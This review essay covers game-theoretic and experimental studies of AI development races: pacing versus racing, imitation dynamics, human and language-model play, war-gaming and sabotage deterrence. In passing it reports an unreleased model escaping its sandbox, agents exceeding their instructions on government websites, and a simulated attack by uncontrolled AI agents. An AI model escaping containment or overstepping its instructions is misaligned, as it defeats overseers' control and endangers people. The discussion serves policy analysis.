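In the example, pacing is worth 1/0.04, or 25, times current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.02 + λ) times annual profit, where λ is the annual risk. That is about 33 times annual profit at a risk of 1 per cent, 20 times at 3 per cent and 12.5 times at 6 per cent. Pacing and racing are worth the same when the risk is 2 per cent a year.

In general, both firms gain from pacing when λ, the yearly risk of disaster, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the yearly growth in profit they would give up. The threshold is therefore higher in a young industry, where profits grow faster. If profits grew ten times as fast as in the example, and investors discounted the future ten times as heavily, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 20 per cent a year before two firms that cared only about profit would want to slow down together.

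The firms also ignore the harm to everyone else. In the original example, at a risk of 1.9 per cent a year, racing is slightly more profitable than pacing, even though it brings a 17 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to slow down if they took some account of the harm to society.

### Why a race can continue when both would rather slow down

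Whether the firms would gain by slowing together is a separate matter from whether they will do so. The paper's main theorem uses Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy from any position, including positions that the firms never reach. There are three regions:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
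|---|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 2% | yes | no |
| between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% | yes | yes |
| above (1 − g)α | above 5% | no | yes |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs. Below it, no promise to pace can hold, because a firm can always secure at least the racing payoff by racing. Its rival can't go faster, so the rival can't make the frontier more dangerous than the firm already does, and a slower rival leaves the firm with more profit. Above the cutoff, a firm that breaks away gains almost no lead, because its rival sees this immediately and races too. Both firms then race, which is worth less to each than pacing.

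The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Suppose that firm is slightly ahead and on the threshold. If it slows from full speed to half speed, it loses 5 percentage points of growth but avoids the risk until its rival catches up. That is worth doing only if the risk is above 5 per cent. If both firms slow down, each loses 5 points but regains 3 because its rival takes less of its business, so the net loss is 2 points. The more AI firms' gains come at each other's expense, the wider the range of risks at which they can be stuck in a race neither wants.

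Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a coordination game. In one of the paper's examples, a leader at the threshold with a small head start gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing. If it slows down and its rival draws level and keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give the leader 0.370.

Two exactly level firms that each firmly expect the other to race could both keep racing at a risk far above the upper cutoff of 5 per cent. If one races, the other cannot make the frontier any safer by slowing down, so it does best to race too, however great the danger. The model rules out joint racing above the cutoff only because the strategy must also make sense for a firm that is ahead. Under the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, which the paper uses when firms can hide their progress, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk.

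A slowdown can also come too late. Suppose that the risk is 3 per cent and both firms are already above the threshold, with T years to wait until safety catches up. During the wait their profits don't grow and the risk continues, so waiting is worth

(1 − e^(−0.09T))/0.09 + 25e^(−0.09T)

times annual profit. Racing is worth 20 times. Waiting is better only if T is less than about five years, so two firms that would happily have paced from the threshold will race on if they have let safety fall six years behind.

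The arrangement that firms prefer is not always the safest. If each firm can respond to the whole history of play, and r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium between the two cutoffs in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold. Each accepts its rival's turn in exchange for its own, and both do better than they would by pacing. The example meets these conditions at a risk of 3 per cent. This result depends on the exponential profit formula, which makes a large lead extremely lucrative, but it is a useful warning that firms can cooperate in taking risks.

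The paper also finds an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each firm's caution also protects the other. A firm can therefore pause and rely partly on its rival's caution, which guarantees it a minimum payoff in every equilibrium that rests on credible threats. A very dangerous race would leave the firms with less than that minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium of this kind. The proof requires g to be above one half and r to be above α, and the example meets neither condition.

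### Faster safety research and patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing firms then lose less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall from 2 and 5 per cent to 1 and 2.5 per cent. In their study of risk compensation, Stafford and colleagues found that an improvement in safety could tempt states to deploy. The effect depends on what the research achieves. A higher g lets firms go faster without any risk, but research that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold encourages them to race. If such research cuts λ from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent, two firms that were pacing with no risk will race and accept a risk of 1.5 per cent a year.

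Faster safety research doesn't always end racing. If the risk is zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance from it, bringing g close to 1 makes pacing cheaper but also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms move away from safety very slowly. For some rates of increase in risk, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

Patience matters only when risk grows with distance past the threshold, because the worst of the danger then comes later. The paper converts a rising risk into an effective hazard, the constant λ that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. Suppose the risk rises by 0.3 percentage points for each year of full-speed development beyond the threshold. With a discount rate of 6 per cent, the effective hazard is about 2.5 per cent, and the firms can pace. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, it is about 1.7 per cent, which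 is below the lower cutoff, so pacing collapses. Investors who want quick returns would have the same effect.

Finally, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that firms can pace permanently only if pacing beats racing at every level of capability they will reach. This result holds for a broader class of profit formulas, as long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff. The firms enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. If they expect some future system to be so profitable that racing for it would be worth the risk, they cannot pace for good, even if pacing is better today.

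### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. In the version of the model with hidden progress, a new capability becomes visible to the rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With constant risk, the value of doing this is

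1/k − e^(−kL) × (1/k − 1/(k + (1 − g)β)),

where k = r − α + gβ + λ. Pacing survives as long as this is no more than the value of pacing, which is 25 in the example. That gives the longest lag at which the firms can still pace:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| below 2% | none |
| 2.1% | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 9 years |
| 5% or more | any lag |

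These lags look long because growth in the example is slow. If growth, discounting and risk were all ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, so the 4.3-year lag would become about five months.

Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this model, that is true only when progress stays hidden for too long. If firms see each other's progress without delay, either both prefer racing or they can sustain pacing. When the delay is long, both may prefer pacing even though each would still gain by secretly racing.

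In the model, a hidden system can do no harm until its maker deploys it. Events in 2026 make this assumption doubtful. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If internal systems are dangerous from the start, a firm that secretly races takes on the risk before it earns anything extra, which makes cheating less attractive. But the firm also exposes its rival to a danger the rival doesn't know about.

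### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. More than 1,300 had signed by September. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could matter a great deal between the two cutoffs, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but it would change nothing below the lower cutoff.

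In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators continuous access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global arrangement. He did not propose to halt training. He argued that an extra year or two would not have been valuable in 2023 but would be now, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He had earlier argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the heads of two rival companies supported him within days.

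One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In the model, this speedup also weakens the firms' own interest in pacing. If full speed doubles and safety research gets no faster, pacing firms give up three times as much growth, and the cutoffs in the example rise from 2 and 5 per cent to 6 and 15 per cent. If safety research also doubles its speed, the cutoffs rise to 4 and 10 per cent. Faster systems may also be more dangerous, so the risk could rise too, but not necessarily by as much.

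Among the critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. President Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The model has only two firms and nobody can enter the market, so it can't settle either objection. It does show that we can infer little about the executives' motives from their support for a slowdown. Firms above the lower cutoff want a joint slowdown because it raises their profits, and firms seeking protection from newcomers want one for the same reason. Executives who fear a catastrophe would ask for one even if it cost their companies money.

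The executives' appeals for outside help are more informative. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies urging governments and rivals to impose restraint they felt unable to exercise alone. If the companies could see clearly what the others were doing and the risk to their profits were high enough, they would only need to agree on what to expect from each other to slow down together. Their requests for government action suggest they doubt at least one of these conditions. Competition law may be another obstacle, since Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

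The model also takes safety progress as given, but nobody knows how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's risk, for example at 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project also expects competitors to need roughly a year to catch up after the leaders stop, so the leaders can add only about 12 months without losing their lead. A lab that would need 18 months at full speed would therefore have about 30 months in total. If safety research is slow, the lab may have to exceed the cap or miss the deadline. A cap of 1 per cent a month would also allow a risk of about 11 per cent a year, more than twice the level at which firms in the slow-growth example would slow down without a cap.

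### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 (*Managing frontier AI risk*). A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. During the pause it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

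This looks like the leader's part in the pacing strategy, in which the firm stops when it finds itself above the threshold and waits for safety to catch up. OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). But the company would judge for itself where the threshold lay, whereas both firms in the model can see it.

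The pause is weak evidence that rivals can slow down together. It lasted 11 days, and in the example a firm that stops for 11 days while its rival races loses only about 0.3 per cent of its profits. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to its rivals, such as its legal liability and its relations with the agencies whose websites its agents had visited. It tied the restart to its own safeguards rather than to competitors' actions. This pause was not coordinated, although Sam Altman had discussed a coordinated one with staff earlier in the month, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

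News that a pause has started or ended can come late even when the company is fairly open. Condon's report appeared six days after the pause began. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. The pause had ended three weeks earlier. A competitor relying on public announcements could have held back for those three weeks, believing that OpenAI was still doing so too.

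### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. Amodei's essay calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

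Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. The terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, though it made no redactions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto, and METR may disclose whether the company has redacted anything and whether its conclusions depend on what was removed.

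METR's early reports show both the value of this access and its limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A competitor would want to know that, but the review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it describes.

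On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) brought the lag down to a few weeks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. A report detailed enough to convince a rival may also help it catch up. Pacing could still work, because a firm in the model only has to know whether its rival has exceeded the agreed speed, and an evaluator could report that without revealing how the rival's systems work.

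An evaluator's conclusion can also be more informative than a company's own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Measuring a firm's speed may be harder than getting evaluators inside it. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, while in the example a racing firm goes exactly twice as fast as a pacing one. An evaluator with this much uncertainty could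 not reliably tell a rival whether the firm was racing or pacing, even with staff inside the company.

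## Races among many developers, in theory and in experiments

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can work out the consequences of every speed they might choose. Real developers may simply copy whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory, which began in biology, studies what happens when many players behave this way. Successful strategies spread and the rest die out, so a population can reach an equilibrium that none of its members calculated.

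Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this idea to AI. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs, each following a fixed strategy such as always taking precautions or never taking them. From time to time a developer compares itself with another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other earns, and β is how closely developers follow success. If β is 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 20 more with a probability of 88 per cent, and one that earns 20 less with a probability of 12 per cent. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

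### A race in which every round rewards carelessness

The model has six quantities, and the letters start afresh here:

- b is what the market pays in each round, which the two developers share in proportion to their speed.
- c is the cost of taking precautions for one round.
- s is the speed of an unsafe developer. A safe one has a speed of 1.
- W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish. An unsafe one needs only W/s.
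- B is the prize for finishing first, which the two split if they tie.
- p is the chance that a developer who never takes precautions suffers a setback and loses everything.

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a developer earns this much in each round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Two safe developers get 2 each from the market and pay 1 each for precautions, which leaves them with 1. If only one is unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the market's total of 4, or 2.4. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because two unsafe developers, with 2 each, do better than two safe ones. Precautions bring no benefit within the round, so the only reason to take them is p, the risk of losing everything later.

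### When unsafe play spreads although safety is better for all

Suppose that the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds. Two safe developers who tie then earn 50 each per round from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe developer who beats a safe one finishes in 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. Average earnings per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
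|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

Developers as a group do better if all are safe when 51 is more than 77(1 − p), which means that p must be above 0.34. When the prize is so large that market earnings hardly matter, the condition becomes

p > 1 − 1/s,

or 0.33 in this example.

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety wins this comparison if 51 + 0.6 is more than (152.4 + 77)(1 − p). With a very large prize, that becomes

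p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 0.78.

When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, therefore, developers who copy one another all end up worse off than if they had all been safe. If p is 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 61 against a safe rival and 31 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns more on average, so it spreads until everybody earns 31, although everybody would earn 51 if all were safe.

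This range contains two of the games described earlier:

| Chance of losing everything | Better for all developers | What spreads | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | Deadlock |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | safe | unsafe | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe | coordination game |
| above 0.78 | safe | safe | coordination game |

If p is 0.7, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one once about 81 per cent of the population is safe. A regulator who used a rule to push the safe share past that point could then withdraw it, and safe play would keep spreading as developers copied the higher earners. If p is 0.6, unsafe play would return as soon as the rule was withdrawn.

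More competitors make the problem worse. In races between five teams, safety is better but unsafe play still spreads when the value is in the range from 0.33 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the other four.

### When regulation is useless or harmful

Above the upper boundary, developers become safe without a rule, so adding one changes nothing. Below the lower boundary, a rule reduces their earnings. If p is 0.2, for example, unsafe developers earn 62 each, and forcing them all to be safe cuts this to 51. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should find out which range a race is in before they regulate it.

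That conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that earnings count per round, so finishing early is valuable, as it would be if developers went straight on to another race. If there is only one race and when it ends doesn't matter, two safe developers share the whole prize, while two unsafe ones share it with probability 1 − p. Safety is then better at any level of risk, and regulation would help at risk levels from zero to 0.67.

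The other assumption is that only the developers' earnings count. A 30 per cent risk of disaster can be worth taking for a developer and still be intolerable to everyone else. Han and colleagues examine a version in which a setback also hurts the safe rival, though it still leaves out harm to people outside the race. The boundaries for short races don't change in this version, because a safe developer who is losing to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose.

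In very long races, the prize is too distant to matter and developers care about each round's earnings. Regulation can then lower their earnings by making them too cautious. Suppose p is 0.2. If nobody checks on precautions, unsafe play spreads and developers earn 1.6 each per round. If a monitor catches unsafe developers half the time, and they earn nothing in a round when they are caught, playing safe earns more whatever the rival does, so everyone becomes safe and earns 1. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races, which again makes sense only if the risk falls on the developers alone.

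Other developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying makes no difference because a one-round lead decides the result. In a long race without monitoring, these developers can keep unsafe play out at risks as low as 25 per cent, but only because the payoff formulas apply no setback to them while they copy an unsafe rival. If they bore the same risk as the rival, the threshold would be 50 per cent, the same level at which safety becomes better for everyone.

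Copying is a reasonable description of how developers behave in repeated races, such as races to dominate one product market after another. It fits a single race to superintelligence poorly, because there is no previous winner to copy and a disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

### Unequal developers on a network

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed up to 1,024 developers on networks where each one races only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe play fell sharply at almost every combination of risk and speed. It fell further when a developer's neighbours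 also tended to be connected to each other.

Earlier work on cooperation in networks suggests why. A hub takes part in many races and has many imitators. If it is unsafe, its neighbours become unsafe too and its earnings fall, whereas a safe hub's neighbours become safe and it keeps earning well, so safety spreads from it. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator might change a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers.

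This is more plausible for the thousands of companies that follow the leading laboratories' practices than for the laboratories themselves. Five laboratories that all compete directly with one another form a fully connected group with no hub, and the dilemma is widest in such groups.

### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into an experiment with the same round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. Of the 471 people they recruited through the website Prolific, 340 finished. Each person ran a company in a race against one other person for at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10,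 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 units each under the 10 per cent cap, 27 under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap. But a single unsafe move against a safe rival wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60 per cent cap, that move carries a 7 per cent risk of losing everything and raises the prize from 50 to 100. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium under any of the three caps.

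In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time under a cap of 10 per cent, 98 per cent under a cap of 60 and 2 per cent under a cap of 90. Participants played unsafely 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time on average. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results. Participants' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

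The evolutionary model can match these averages, but the best fit is at β = 0.01. At that value, a developer would copy another who earned 20 units more only 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The participants responded much less to payoffs than developers do in the theory.

The main positive finding, that people were more likely to take risks after their rival had, is also less certain than it first appears. In the researchers' main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the regression they had planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main model and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may have come from pairs who were reckless throughout.

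The participants had an average age of 28, and 44 per cent of them came from South Africa. They played for a couple of pounds, and a setback affected only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a company's board would endanger other people in order to win. But raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent had no visible effect, which gives some reason to doubt policies that rely on developers adjusting finely to the size of a risk.

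### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, gave the two-player race to seven language models and recorded 60 runs of each. It compared their first five rounds with those of the 340 people:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

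People and models also differed in how varied their play was, which the averages don't show. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. Every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, as did 93 per cent of the runs by Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half its runs matched none of the eleven patterns. A researcher who used any of these models to stand in for a population of developers would miss most of the ways people play.

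Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which looks like the fear of falling behind. When the instructions described its executive as very tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed, with 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension with 685 questions, but only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. In another test with the same model, describing the game through different stories changed its moves when the letter P stood for the safe option, but not when Q did.

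These results are weak evidence of how companies behave. They would matter more to a company that let one of these models make its decisions, because the choice of model and a sentence in the instructions could affect those decisions more than the risk does.

### Language models in 1,535 dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench*, first posted in February 2026, covers more situations but lets a model choose only once in each. The researchers selected risks that involve several actors from a public catalogue of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 write scenarios around them. In one, the model advises a defence minister who must either limit autonomous weapons or press ahead while a rival faces the same choice. The text states how good each outcome would be for the minister. The set has 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken, 317 stag hunts and smaller numbers of three other games.

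Across 15 models, 39 per cent of choices were not the ones that would produce the best total outcome. The gap between models was enormous. This is how often some of them made the cooperative choice:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

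A purely self-interested player would never cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma but might in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash fits that description, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. These two therefore don't follow the reasoning that the race models attribute to states and firms. Additions to the game, such as a mediator, improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent.

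The benchmark counts racing in a prisoner's dilemma as a failure, although it is the minister's rational choice under game theory. Its scenarios also state the payoffs, so they can't help settle the dispute about real AI races, which is over what the payoffs are. GPT-5.1 both wrote and screened the scenarios, and human readers checked only 30 of them. Results like these also become outdated quickly. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the researchers could run them again.

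### Experts around a table

Role-playing games involve people who know the subject. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it can invent itself, and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice, including whether the final AI system is safe.

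No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Ignorance can't explain this, because at least 39 of the sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many players argued for safety while in character. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually tried to cheat.

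This resembles what the models predict for players in a prisoner's dilemma, but the game's design also encourages this behavior. Teams have victory conditions and know the session will end soon. As in the repeated RAND model, restraint is hard to sustain when everyone knows the last round is coming. After an agreement, the facilitator also asked each team in private whether it would comply or defect, which reminded teams that they could defect.

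Some of the other lessons partly reflect how the game was set up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies generally outpaced governments, but say they designed the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. They also found China steadier than the United States in reducing risk. However, most sessions took place in Britain or the United States and none of the listed venues was in China, so this finding mainly shows how outsiders imagine the Chinese government.

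The evidence is also informal. The three facilitators helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions and wrote client reports on about a quarter, so they relied partly on memory. They say that some events, such as an attack by the team in second place, happened in "quite a few" games, but they don't give counts. Their account is more useful for suggesting moves that a modeller might have left out, such as stealing a rival's system in the final turn, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

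### Officials who don't know which game they are in

RAND's Day After AGI exercises included people who had held the relevant jobs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played senior American officials advising the president after a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

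Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. The other 33 participants were analysts, nearly half of them junior. In principle, the exercises come closer to studying real decision-makers than anything else described here, but the participants in three of the four runs were mostly analysts.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so above all they asked for a faster way to identify the attacker.

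Players in a toy model usually know from the start what game they are playing, whereas these participants spent much of their time trying to work it out. A modeller could represent this uncertainty by giving each state an estimate of the probability that its rival caused the crisis, and the state's choice between confrontation and cooperation would then depend on that estimate. The exercises can't show how China would respond to either choice, because every participant was on the American side.

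## Threats of sabotage and attack

In the races described so far, a developer can change only its own speed. But a state can also slow its rival, for instance by corrupting a training run, or by cutting the power to a data centre or bombing it. Political scientists have a standard model of why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it. In that model, the decision to attack depends heavily on how suddenly power is about to shift.

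### Why a weakening state may attack first

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose they share something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and the damage from war leaves each state worse off by 0.1 per period. If state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 per period from war, and state B can expect 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war.

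Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that one of the two main reasons rational states may fight is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI would make this problem worse, because AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, and a state may not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore go to war expecting to win.

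Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later want to break. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how this can cause a war when power shifts. Suppose B is weak now but growing. B would like to prevent an attack by making concessions to A until it is strong, but it would have to continue them afterwards, and by then it will want to stop. A foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

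Let p be A's chance of winning now, p′ its chance after the shift, and δ the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. Attacking now is worth

(p − k)/(1 − δ).

If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 1 today. From the next period on, B will concede only what A could get by fighting, which is p′ − k. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p′ − k)/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.6, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 5 to A. If A's chance of winning will fall to p′ = 0.2 next period, peace is worth at most 1.9, so A attacks even if B offers it the whole prize today. If it will fall only to 0.55, peace can be worth 5.05, and the two states can settle. A attacks if p′ is below about 0.54, so a fall of about six percentage points in a single period is enough to cause a war.

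A shift of the same total size need not lead to war if it happens slowly. If A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 per cent in eight steps of five points, B can always offer enough to keep the peace, though it has to start by giving A 95 per cent of the prize. Greater losses from war can also prevent an attack, but they have to be very large. If p′ is 0.2, A attacks unless k is at least 0.5, meaning that after a war A loses the equivalent of half the prize in every period. When k is above 0.5, no shift in power makes attacking worthwhile.

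*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The laggard is in A's position, because the leader cannot credibly promise to hold back once it has a superintelligence. The shift could be sudden if automated AI research quickly widens a small lead, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, but a laggard that fears the leader's AGI has to decide whether to attack before that AGI exists.

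The leader may also attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states won't start wars, because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan were weaker but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A state that had just built AGI might likewise attack to stop others from catching up.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a game

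In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace by relying on the laggard's readiness to attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

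*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff of this kind may be what happens by default. To be stable, it would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. We can write the standoff as a game with four moves:

1. The leader either makes a bid for superintelligence or holds back.
2. The laggard sees some signs of what the leader is doing, but cannot be certain.
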